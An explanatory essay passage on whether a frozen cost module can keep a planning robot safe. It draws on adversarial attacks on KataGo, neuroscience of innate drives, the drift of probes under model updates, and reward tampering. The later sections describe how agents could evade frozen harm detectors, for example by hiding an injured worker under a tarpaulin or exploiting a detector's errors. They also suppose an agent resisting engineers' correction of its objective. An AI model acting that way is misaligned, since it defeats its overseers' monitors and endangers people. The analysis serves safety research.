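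This defense took a lot of computing power, because finding the attacks required 18 times as much as learning to resist them. It also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the hardened version. This resembles the loss of accuracy in robust image classifiers, although Go doesn't require a trade-off between playing well and resisting attacks.

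The third defense tested whether the flaw came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and might therefore misjudge a large loop. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players with deep search, but lost 78% of its games to a retrained adversary. The attacker's compute looks high in the table because this program had little training and the figure includes the compute used to train the original adversary. The retraining alone took less compute than training the program. Tseng and colleagues also mention that another group's hybrid of the two network types was more robust but still vulnerable.

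In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says the problem is "still unsolved" from a research perspective. The added positions have corrected the vast majority of KataGo's misjudgments of loops, but loops can combine with so many other features of a position that the network still misjudges some combinations. He notes that people usually understand the idea after seeing a few examples.

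### Skill and reliability

KataGo's record is evidence that greater capability alone will not make detectors reliable. It plays far better than any human on average, yet it makes game-losing mistakes that an amateur could almost always avoid. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. LeCun expects engineers to refine guardrails as they refined jet engines. To do that, they would need to search for failures deliberately, because years of ordinary use may not reveal them.

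More hopefully, the defenses usually made attacks harder to carry out or less effective, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. KataGo also learned almost entirely by playing itself, and loops are rare in such games. A harm detector built on a general-purpose model would start with much broader knowledge and might learn a new kind of danger from a few examples, as people learn about loops. That would be an improvement in generalization, which KataGo did not gain by becoming skilled at Go. But Go was an unusually easy case to defend, with exact rules and a limited number of legal moves.

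The comparison with a planner is imperfect because the adversary was a separate program, trained for about 2,200 processor-days solely to beat KataGo, and it could win only by exploiting errors. A planner looks for a plan that scores well on its task, so it will find a detector's error only if the error improves some plan's score. KataGo's own search is a closer match, and it rarely led to loops when KataGo played itself. That is somewhat reassuring, but once an adversary steered the game toward a loop, KataGo's search chose moves that allowed it.

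In other ways, a planner has an easier job than the adversary. The adversary could only make legal moves, alternated turns with KataGo, and received no gradients. LeCun's actor chooses every action in its plan and receives the detector's gradients.

Freezing the detector makes it easier to attack, because a learning agent could practice against it for as long as it needed, just as the adversary could against a fixed copy of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying other defenses next, including a program that keeps updating during an attack, but a detector inside a fixed objective module could not update.

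## Innate drives and learned recognition in the brain

Brains seem to combine fixed drives with detectors that keep learning, and LeCun took them as a model. In his 2022 paper, he likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotions. The comparison is encouraging for his design because people are born with drives and can plan years ahead, yet few devote their lives to fooling those drives.

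The amygdala is an odd model for a module that never learns, though. A rat that repeatedly gets a shock after a tone learns to freeze at the tone alone, and much of that learning takes place in the amygdala. Byrnes, whose objection to LeCun's design grew out of his work on the brain, looks for the fixed part elsewhere.

### How a drive can respond to what it can't recognize

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala, starts out more or less random and learns during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on genetically specified circuits. It contains the innate drives, which make eating when hungry feel good and pain feel bad. Byrnes compares this subsystem to the reward function in reinforcement learning.

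Drives like hunger and pain are relatively easy to build in, as are the battery and joint-force terms in LeCun's module. Compassion is harder because it depends on a learned idea, such as that a friend is in pain. That idea is a pattern of activity somewhere in the cortex, and the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it, since that depends on what the person learns. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Programmers face much the same problem when they try to write a penalty for harming people.

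The general solution he proposes is for a crude innate detector to train a better one. Suppose the genes wire up a circuit that responds to two dark spots above a third on a bright oval. It sends a signal *s*, which is 1 when such a pattern is in view and 0 otherwise. A predictor in the learning subsystem receives *x*, the cortex's much richer description of the situation, and learns to predict the signal by reducing the error

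(s − v(x))²

where v(x) is the prediction. If a baby hears footsteps and a face then appears four times out of five, the prediction for footsteps settles at about 0.8. The predictor can also learn to respond to a parent's voice or the back of a parent's head, which the crude circuit would miss. The steering subsystem reacts to the prediction as well as to the signal, for instance by calming the baby when v(x) is high. An innate drive for company can then respond to footsteps, although no gene describes them.

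LeCun's critic learns from the intrinsic cost in a similar way. But as Byrnes reads LeCun's design, the frozen module has to recognize joy and pain by itself. In Byrnes's account of the brain, only the crude circuit is fixed, and the brain keeps learning the richer recognition.

Engineers could try this with a robot by penalizing it for sudden, loud, high-pitched cries, which are much easier to specify in code than injuries. A predictor trained on cries could learn that a crate in a worker's path tends to precede one. It would learn little about injuries that knock people unconscious, because those are silent. The robot could also avoid the penalty by keeping its microphone out of earshot.

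The brain's version evidently works better than that, but nobody knows exactly what it consists of. Byrnes has guessed that writing it down would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and he says he would feel better if someone knew what those lines were.

### How much of this is established

Parts of this account are standard neuroscience. The hypothalamus and brainstem control hunger and other basic drives, and groups of neurons in the rodent hypothalamus can trigger innate social behavior. Human newborns turn their eyes toward face-like patterns immediately after birth, when much of the cortex is still immature. *Fast Detector/First Responder* describes a theory based on this observation, in which an innate preference in evolutionarily older parts of the brain guides newborns toward faces while the cortex gradually becomes specialized for them.

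The leading candidate for the crude detector is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus* (Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2014) found that neurons there responded faster to three dark blobs on a bright oval than to photographs of faces. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the colliculus may serve as an innate face detector.

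A later paper, *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023), complicates this account. The researchers recorded from 222 neurons in the superior colliculus of two macaques and found a preference for faces within 50 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 100 in the cortical areas that specialize in objects and faces. When they temporarily silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, the colliculus almost stopped responding to pictures, even though its direct connection from the eyes was intact.

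The fast detector therefore seems to depend on the visual cortex, which belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem. If so, the brain's fixed circuits may have the same weakness as LeCun's module, which receives its input from a trained encoder. The macaques were also adults, so the experiment can't show that the preference is innate. Simple wiring could plausibly produce it, though. A model that Yu and colleagues built from basic edge filters distinguished faces from other objects about 80% of the time, but they had to train its final layer.

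A social drive needs to detect more than the presence of a face. *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) reports that one group of neurons in this region responds quickly to threatening expressions and another responds later to fearful ones. This is closer to what Byrnes needs, but the paper says the specific steps in processing expressions are still unclear.

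The clean division into two systems, and the claim that predictors of this kind underlie compassion, are Byrnes's hypothesis. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, whose author proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific cost functions into the brain, calls his work a "remarkable synthesis". However, the hypothesis draws on other people's experiments and still needs to be tested directly.

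### Gull chicks and striped rods

Crude innate detectors should be easy to fool, and biologists have known for decades that some are. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks model heads to find out which features set off the pecking.

Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited* that the chicks in Tinbergen's original data pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though people often cite his experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later decided that he had shown them the red model too often, and he adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment. When ten Cate and colleagues tested both procedures, red got the most pecks if the chicks saw all the models equally often, but not if they saw red more often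 than the other colors, so Tinbergen's correction was about right.

He and a colleague, Perdeck, also found that chicks peck even more at a thin red rod with three white stripes, which looks little like a gull. An artificial stimulus that gets a stronger response than the natural one is called supernormal. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested a related species with the rod and with model heads that each had one of the rod's features.

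| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The four features separately added 11.0 pecks in total, and the rod, which has all four, added 10.5. The response to the combined features is therefore roughly the sum of their separate effects, so someone can raise it one feature at a time without making the model look more like a gull.

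The size of the effect varied. In another of Ross-Smith's tests, chicks gave the rod 21.7 pecks and the ordinary head 17.1, and in a third the difference was not significant. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the rod resembles the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, but chicks pecked no more at a model of that view than at an ordinary head. The stripes may instead resemble the segments of worms, which chicks eat, or the preference may be an accident of the chick's nervous system.

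Exaggerated stimuli don't always produce a stronger response. The begging calls of cuckoo chicks are a classic example of a supernormal stimulus because they can get other birds to feed the chick. But when researchers played the calls to barn swallows, an uncommon host, the parents did not bring more food and the males brought less, according to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*.

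### Pictures that excite a neuron more than real objects do

Tinbergen tested features by hand, but a computer can search for them automatically. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding*, ran such a search on neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to particular kinds of objects. A generator network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. A monkey looked at each of 40 pictures for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded the neuron's spikes. The program kept the ten lists whose pictures produced the most spikes, made 30 new ones by mixing and altering the old ones, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds.

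The search took one to three hours and needed no information about the neuron's wiring. During an experiment, the response to the evolved pictures rose by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the monkey, while the response to ordinary reference pictures changed little. The neuron's strongest responses to evolved and natural pictures differed significantly in 25 of 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the response to the evolved picture was stronger.

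The winning pictures were strange but not meaningless. Out of 2,550 natural pictures, one cell responded most to those of monkeys' heads and torsos. For that cell, the search produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish blob with dark spots. The generator had learned from real photographs, which probably kept the search from producing anything like the color mosaic that a classifier labeled a tabby cat.

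In the same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo searched a model of the neurons instead. MIT News describes their models as artificial networks trained on more than a million labeled images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* explains that researchers using this approach fit a model to a neuron's recorded responses, optimize a picture until the model predicts very high activity, and then show the picture to the monkey.

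DiCarlo's group later used a similar method to ask how small a change could be and still have a large effect. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, measured each recording site's sensitivity as

average over pictures x of max over δ of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

where *r* is the firing rate, δ is a change of limited size, and σ is how much the firing rate normally varies from picture to picture. Dividing by σ allows a comparison between neurons and the units of an artificial network. Each day the researchers attacked their model of the neurons, showed the altered pictures to a monkey, and retrained the model on the results. By the sixth day, their smallest changes had 2.7 times the effect they had had on the second.

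They then took pictures from the category that each site responded to least and altered them slightly, by about 2.6% of the brightness range per pixel value at the usual image size. The average response rose to 310 spikes per second, well above the sites' response of 216 to the categories they responded to most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like anything from those categories.

Units in an ordinary image classifier were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, but units in adversarially trained classifiers were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons may be more sensitive than measured, because the researchers could attack them only through an imperfect model and may have missed the worst changes. These results weaken the case that copying the brain's neurons would be enough to make a detector robust.

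However, the experiment did not test whether the altered pictures could fool the animal, since each picture targeted a single neural site and the monkey only had to look at the screen. Adversarially trained classifiers still misjudge many altered images, but Guo and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated similar brittleness in biological vision with alterations of comparable strength. The brain may combine its neurons' signals in a way that cancels many of their errors, or attackers may never have had enough access to the brain to reveal such brittleness.

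The direction of a change can matter more than its size. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared two sets of pictures, some synthesized to excite a neuron and others made by randomly altering the picture that excited that neuron most. The randomly altered pictures were closer to that best picture, pixel for pixel, but got only 55% of the response. Random changes are therefore a weak test of what a search can do.

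Researchers have also applied the technique to the amygdala, the structure in LeCun's comparison. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes models that predict the amygdala's activity from what a person sees, and a search for pictures that raise the predicted activity. Because the search relied on the models, a high score is a prediction of how a real amygdala would respond, and it could be as wrong as a planner's prediction about the world.

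### Why people rarely fool their own drives

Biological detectors make errors that a search can find, but people, the best planners in nature, mostly don't search for them. If a brain can combine fixed drives with powerful planning, perhaps a machine can too. How reassuring this is depends on why people don't search for the errors.

One reason is that people can't measure how their own neurons respond. Ponce and colleagues needed an electrode to record how strongly a neuron responded to each picture. People also can't calculate which change to a scene would excite a given circuit. They have only the feeling that follows an experience, which is a slow and noisy guide. These limits don't protect LeCun's design, because its actor receives the gradients of its own cost module.

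Another reason is that people's learned values steer them away. Byrnes, for example, has no interest in taking heroin. In his account of the brain, his predictors have learned only from what he has heard about addiction, never from the euphoria itself, so taking heroin seems bad when he thinks of it.

Suppose a person's predictors assign −5 to the idea of taking heroin, while the innate reward from an actual dose would be +100. The person chooses based on the −5. LeCun's actor applies the intrinsic cost directly to the predicted future, so if its world model is accurate, it would choose based on the +100 without ever having tried the drug. An engineer could instead let only the critic score imagined futures. That would keep the +100 out of planning, but the critic would then have to judge unfamiliar plans without help from the intrinsic cost.

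The innate signals also keep correcting the predictors. Suppose a child's predictor for company responds to a coat on a hook, and the false prediction shrinks by a fifth each time no face appears. After ten such errors, it has fallen to about 11% of its original strength. A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* applied this to compassion, arguing that someone might prefer not to register another person's pain, but that this recognition can't drift far as long as real faces keep providing evidence. The commenter added that the theory could be tested, though not ethically, by checking whether the recognition drifts in a person who sees no faces for months, even in pictures.

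As with LeCun's critic, this process can correct a predictor but not the fixed detector that trains it. If a doll's face triggers the innate circuit, the predictor will correctly learn that dolls trigger it. Animals have some protection against such false triggers because their responses often fade with repetition, as the gull chicks' interest in the red model did, whereas a frozen network gives a film loop the same score every time.

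People have also built their good record with only human planning ability. When asked what would happen if people had radically enhanced intelligence and could invent every possible technology, Byrnes said he wasn't sure.

### Drugs and engineered food

Some people end up pursuing a false reward, and heroin is the clearest case. It acts chemically on the brain's reward circuits. This is closer to tampering with the memory register that holds a score than to an adversarial example, because heroin doesn't resemble anything good that a detector could mistake it for.

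Addiction shows that a strong false reward can take over a person's planning, though it doesn't always. People with an addiction can plan skillfully and persistently to get another dose, sometimes while sincerely wanting to stop. This fits Byrnes's account, in which a plan that seemed bad before the first dose can become attractive once the predictors have learned from the reward. But many people who try addictive drugs never become addicted, and pain, poverty and the company people keep all affect the risk.

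Engineered foods come closer to fooling a detector, because they work through taste. A manufacturer can vary the sugar, fat, salt and texture of a snack, try the versions on tasters and keep the ones they like best. In this search, liking is the proxy score and nourishment is part of the true score. Calling the result a supernormal stimulus is plausible but partly speculative. Snacks contain real calories, and people also overeat because food is cheap, convenient and well advertised.

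The manufacturer also does the searching, rather than the eater, much as a separate program searched for KataGo's mistakes. Eaters often plan to avoid such foods. A shopper may leave cookies off her list because she knows she would finish the packet. She can learn to do this because overeating has later consequences that her other drives respond to, such as a stomachache or a doctor's disapproval. LeCun's critic could learn similar caution from an injury that the harm detector missed, but only if another term in the intrinsic cost responded, perhaps to the anger of the people who found the worker.

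## What freezing the module protects and what it leaves open

In Byrnes's account, a brain keeps its innate drives fixed while the recognition systems around them keep learning. LeCun's design also has a lot of learning around its fixed module. Freezing the module protects its code and weights, but the cost of a situation also depends on other parts of the agent, all of which can change.

| Part | What it supplies | How a change could hide an injury |
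|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Raw images and readings | Dust on the lens blurs the worker |
| Encoder | The latent state of the present scene | Retraining represents injuries in a way the detector doesn't respond to |
| World model | Latent states of imagined futures | It wrongly predicts that the crate will miss |
| Critic | A forecast of the module's later output | It forecasts a low cost for a wobbly stack |
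| Configurator | The weight of each cost term | It turns down the injury term for an urgent delivery |

The configurator can weaken the injury penalty even when perception works perfectly. If it multiplies the injury term by 0.001, the penalty drops from 1,000 points to 1. A minimum weight in the fixed code would prevent that. But in LeCun's design, the configurator also primes the perception module to extract whatever matters for the current task, and a robot primed to look for crates might overlook people.

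Terms about the robot's own body depend much less on these parts because fixed code can read a gauge directly, while an injury term has to go through the encoder.

### The same injury after a rotation

Suppose the latent state consists of two numbers. A frozen detector uses the first as its harm score and flags anything above 0.7. A crushed hand produces the latent state (1, 0), and a passing forklift produces (0, −1). As the agent keeps learning, retraining rotates the encoder's whole representation by 60 degrees.

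| Scene | Latent state before | Score before | Latent state after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushed hand | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| Passing forklift | (0, −1) | 0 | (0.87, −0.5) | 0.87 |

The detector now misses the injury and flags the forklift, although the module has not changed. A rotation by an angle θ multiplies the injury's score by cos θ, so the crushed hand's score stays above the threshold up to about 46 degrees. A milder injury that scored 0.8 would drop below it after 29 degrees.

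The usual training of LeCun's type of world model does nothing to prevent such a rotation. It teaches the encoder and the predictor to make each predicted latent state ẑ match the actual one, z. If both networks rotate their outputs by the same rotation R, the error stays the same:

‖Rẑ − Rz‖² = ‖ẑ − z‖²

*Social-JEPA* (2026) concludes that separately trained models can end up with different coordinates for the same structure. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, adds a second training term that pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. This stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector, but it doesn't fix the orientation of the coordinates, because rotating such a distribution leaves it unchanged. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) found that training of this kind recovered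 the hidden structure of its test data up to a rotation.

The system can still reach a goal image when the encoder's representation rotates, because the goal and the prediction rotate together. A frozen detector does not rotate with them. An encoder that continues training from its current weights may rotate much less than one trained from scratch, but the prediction error does not push it to rotate back.

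### How the cost could train perception

According to one sentence in LeCun's 2022 paper, the gradient of the cost passes back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning". In planning, the gradient changes only the proposed actions, but in learning it changes the networks' weights, which allows for something worse than random drift.

Suppose the camera has already recorded the crushed hand. Changing the encoder's weights can't heal the hand, so it can lower the penalty only by representing the image differently. If the injury's latent state lies at an angle θ from the detector's direction, the penalty is 1,000 cos θ and its slope is −1,000 sin θ, so each gradient step increases the angle once it is above zero. The penalty is 985 points at 10 degrees, 500 at 60 and zero at 90. Prediction error need not rise, provided that the predictor's outputs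 rotate with the encoder's. The same gradients could also train the world model to predict fewer injuries.

LeCun presumably intended something more useful, such as teaching perception which details matter to the agent. Engineers can avoid the problem by training the encoder and the world model using only prediction errors. Maes and colleagues train this way, using no reward or task cost.

### Detectors on updated language models

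Most tests of whether frozen detectors still work after further training use language models. Developers often monitor these models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, and then update the model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for harmful requests, private data and two other concepts, then applied 12 kinds of update to two models. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Storing the model's weights less precisely lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about one in seven the AUC fell below 0.70. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information the probes relied on had usually survived.

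The results in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, are much more reassuring. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

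Part of the explanation is that rotation has little effect on ranking unless the angle is large. If the harmful and harmless examples form two equally round clouds, a probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ, which is 87% at 30 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. A 60-degree rotation would lower a probe's AUC from 0.93 to about 0.77. The probes on one group of successors kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than their angles predicted, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that didn't affect the probes' scores.

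The two studies also read the models' internal states at different positions. Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight word fragments of plain text, while Duan read them at the final position of a chat prompt, just before the model answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship carried over well at positions within the text, but less well where the model forms its answer. The difference in position may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

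A fixed objective needs more than a good ranking, though, because the threshold is frozen too. If an update lowers every score by 0.4, the ranking stays perfect, but the crushed hand falls from 1 to 0.6 and the detector misses it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and tested them on 16 public model updates. These are four of their results, the first with a different set of prompts from the rest:

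| Update | False alarms after, relative to before | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2, base model to first fine-tuned model | 5.9 times | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2, final training step | 1.1 times | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

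The second row is the dangerous one for a harm detector, because the probe lost half its detections while its AUC hardly changed. Duan's criteria would not have flagged the problem. Most failures instead produced more false alarms, and 7 of the 18 cases showed neither problem. Shire and Kim also found that false alarms are easy to fix by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This requires someone to notice the update and unlock the threshold.

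The detector's confidence is a poor sign of whether it still works. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added artificial shifts to the inputs of a toxicity classifier. Its AUC fell to chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They describe the smallest damaging shift as about one degree, but by their formula, random noise of that size in 896 dimensions would turn the input vector by about 31 degrees, so the result is weak evidence about small updates.

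The objective for these updates also did not reward changing a probe's score. Training a model against detectors of its internal states can teach it to evade the detectors instead of behaving as intended.

### When a new world model replaces the old one

A rotation preserves every distinction in the old representation, but a new world model may contain different ones. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). If an agent's goal refers to states in its world model and the agent replaces that model, the goal may no longer be well defined. An old model might represent each worker as an object that is either intact or damaged. A new one might represent organs, nerves and moods, and it would be unclear whether an uninjured worker in shock counts as damaged.

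De Blanc proposed translating the new states into old ones. The agent looks for the translation under which actions have the most similar effects in both models, then gives each new state the value of its old counterpart. This can fail when the world is symmetrical. In a corridor with two identical ends, a translation that swaps left and right fits as well as the correct one, so an agent whose goal was to reach the left end might walk to the right end. LeCun's world models have a similar ambiguity, since every rotation of their representations gives the same prediction error.

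Engineers can remove that ambiguity by showing both encoders the same images. They can use the resulting pairs of latent states to fit a map A from the new representation to the old one, then give the detector Az instead of z. In the example, A would rotate everything back by 60 degrees, and the crushed hand would score 1 again. Duan fitted such maps without any labels and repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC or its AUC exceeded 0.70. Shire and Kim found that the maps often left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5, so engineers should reset the detector's threshold too.

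The map is another learned part that the fixed module depends on, and engineers have to refit it after every update. It is small and easy to test, but it can restore only the old detector's ability to recognize harm, so it doesn't help with any kind of harm that detector never learned to recognize.

### Freezing the encoder too

The alternative is to freeze the encoder too, as Zhou and colleagues did in DINO-WM. The latent state of a given image then never changes, so the frozen detector trained on those states always gives the same output for that image.

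Freezing the detector also preserves its flaws. Suppose the warehouse starts charging lithium batteries, and a damaged one gives off toxic fumes. A detector trained on cuts and crushed hands may not react to a worker who is coughing and dizzy. Or engineers may discover that the planner has been exploiting an error in the detector. In either case, they can't retrain it without unlocking it. If they leave it unlocked and keep training it, the 1,000-point penalty applies to different situations after each round, so the objective effectively changes even though its formula stays the same.

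LeCun has taken positions on both sides of this dilemma. His 2022 paper rules out "external modifications" to the intrinsic cost, but in his later comparison with jet engines, engineers refine guardrails for decades. These positions are compatible if engineers change the module only between releases. That seems to be the most sensible reading, but it means safety depends on how well they test each new version.

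Freezing a general encoder doesn't necessarily make the agent much less capable. Maes and colleagues compared DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder, with their own LeWorldModel, which trains a small encoder and a predictor together. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster and did better at pushing a block and at reaching with a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did better at moving between two rooms and slightly better at moving a cube. Its encoder had learned from about 124 million images, and a linear probe recovered the block's angle from it more accurately than from LeWorldModel's encoder, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.90.

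Pictures decoded from LeWorldModel's predictions showed the overall scene but lost details such as the angle of the robot's gripper. A harm detector might need such details to distinguish gripping a sleeve from gripping an arm. Tian and colleagues found adversarial plans with both models, so neither choice of encoder prevents them.

### A frozen copy as the judge

The policy and its judge can also have separate networks, so that the policy learns while the judge stays fixed. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used this setup to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. They started with Google's Gemma-3-12B and kept a frozen copy of it.

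1. The policy writes a long answer, and probes mark the claims that are probably false.
2. For each marked claim, the policy decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short response.
3. The frozen copy reads that response, and other probes use the copy's internal states to estimate whether the response has fixed the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score well, changing the policy's weights but not those of the copy or the probes.

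The policy can influence its score only through the text it writes, because changes to its internal states don't reach the judge. This rules out the kind of failure in the rotation example. When the policy wrote 32 responses to each marked claim and the reward probes helped pick one, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy becoming more truthful. Inserting the corrections while the policy was still writing made the rest of the answer more careful, which accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13.

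The results suggest that the policy learned the task and not merely how to fool the judge. A separate model with web search measured the false claims, although that model had also supplied the labels for training the probes. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained policy's internal states as on the frozen copy's. But training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that evasion could appear with longer training. A policy can still find text that the frozen copy misjudges, as policies did with other frozen reward models.

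A robot could use the same arrangement to evaluate what has already happened, by running a frozen encoder and detector on each new camera image. Planning is harder because the planner represents imagined futures only as its own latent states, which the frozen detector can't read. Mootz and colleagues tested a separate safety encoder that avoids this problem by evaluating the current image together with the proposed action, but it can evaluate only one action ahead.

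To judge longer plans, engineers could train a second predictor that works in the frozen encoder's representation, as DINO-WM's predictor does. The second predictor could keep learning without changing what the detector's inputs mean. But the agent would have to predict every future twice, and a planner could still exploit the second predictor's errors.

### Tampering with the objective

In the cases so far, the module's inputs changed as a side effect of training, but an agent might also interfere with its objective as part of a plan. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing the code that computes the reward, changing the inputs to that code, and changing the feedback that trains it.

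Suppose a robot could overwrite its injury term with a zero. Doing so would help an agent that tries to make its future readings as good as possible. But an agent that judges plans by its current objective has a reason not to, because it predicts that workers would keep getting hurt, and its current injury term still penalizes the plan by 1,000 points for each of them. LeCun's actor applies the present module to predicted states, so it should avoid this kind of tampering even if the module isn't locked.

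The critic is a possible exception, because it learns from the costs stored in memory. If a fault made the module output zero, the memory would record low costs, and the critic would learn to assign low costs to whatever had led to the fault. Freezing the module makes such faults less likely, but the stored costs need protection too.

Judging plans by the current objective does not stop an agent from tampering with that objective's inputs. If covering an injured worker with a tarpaulin lowers the harm score the current detector would give the predicted scene, the plan still looks good to the agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. LeCun's world model is supposed to fill in what the sensors miss, so it might still represent the worker under the tarpaulin. But that belief comes from learned networks, and if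 they are trained only to predict the encoder's output for the next image, they may learn that covered workers are no longer injured.

If the detector keeps learning, an agent can tamper with the feedback that trains it. A robot could, for instance, steer its cameras so that the people labeling its recordings never see an injury. An agent that judges plans by its current objective has no reason to make the next detector more lenient, because it would expect a more lenient detector to lead to more injuries by its current standard. But if it foresees that it will later act on whatever objective it has then, it may have a reason to keep its current objective, and so to resist engineers who want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can lack this reason if it plans as though its objective will never change.

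### What the lock does secure

Freezing the module closes the feedback channel for as long as the module stays frozen. It also prevents drift through gradient updates, so further training cannot shrink the 1,000-point penalty or make the detector miss injuries it recognized at release, provided it receives the same latent states. An ordinary policy lacks this protection, because training on new tasks can unintentionally weaken behavior it learned earlier.

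Engineers can also test a fixed module more thoroughly than one that keeps changing. Each error they find is in the version in use, so a year of testing adds to what they know about it. Mootz and colleagues' guarantee for their safety filters requires the encoder and the classifier to be fixed before anyone sees the calibration examples. It also requires enough recordings of dangerous actions, at least 49 for a miss rate of 2% and 9,999 for a rate of 0.01%. If the encoder changes, engineers have to run those recordings through the new version and set the threshold again.

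Freezing the module also makes changes easy to trace. Engineers can check whether anyone has altered the module's file by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. They can record who approved each new release and which tests it passed. After an accident, investigators can run the logged latent states through the same module that scored them to find out whether the detector missed the injury. To find out whether the encoder was at fault instead, they would also need the camera images and a copy of the encoder as it was that day.
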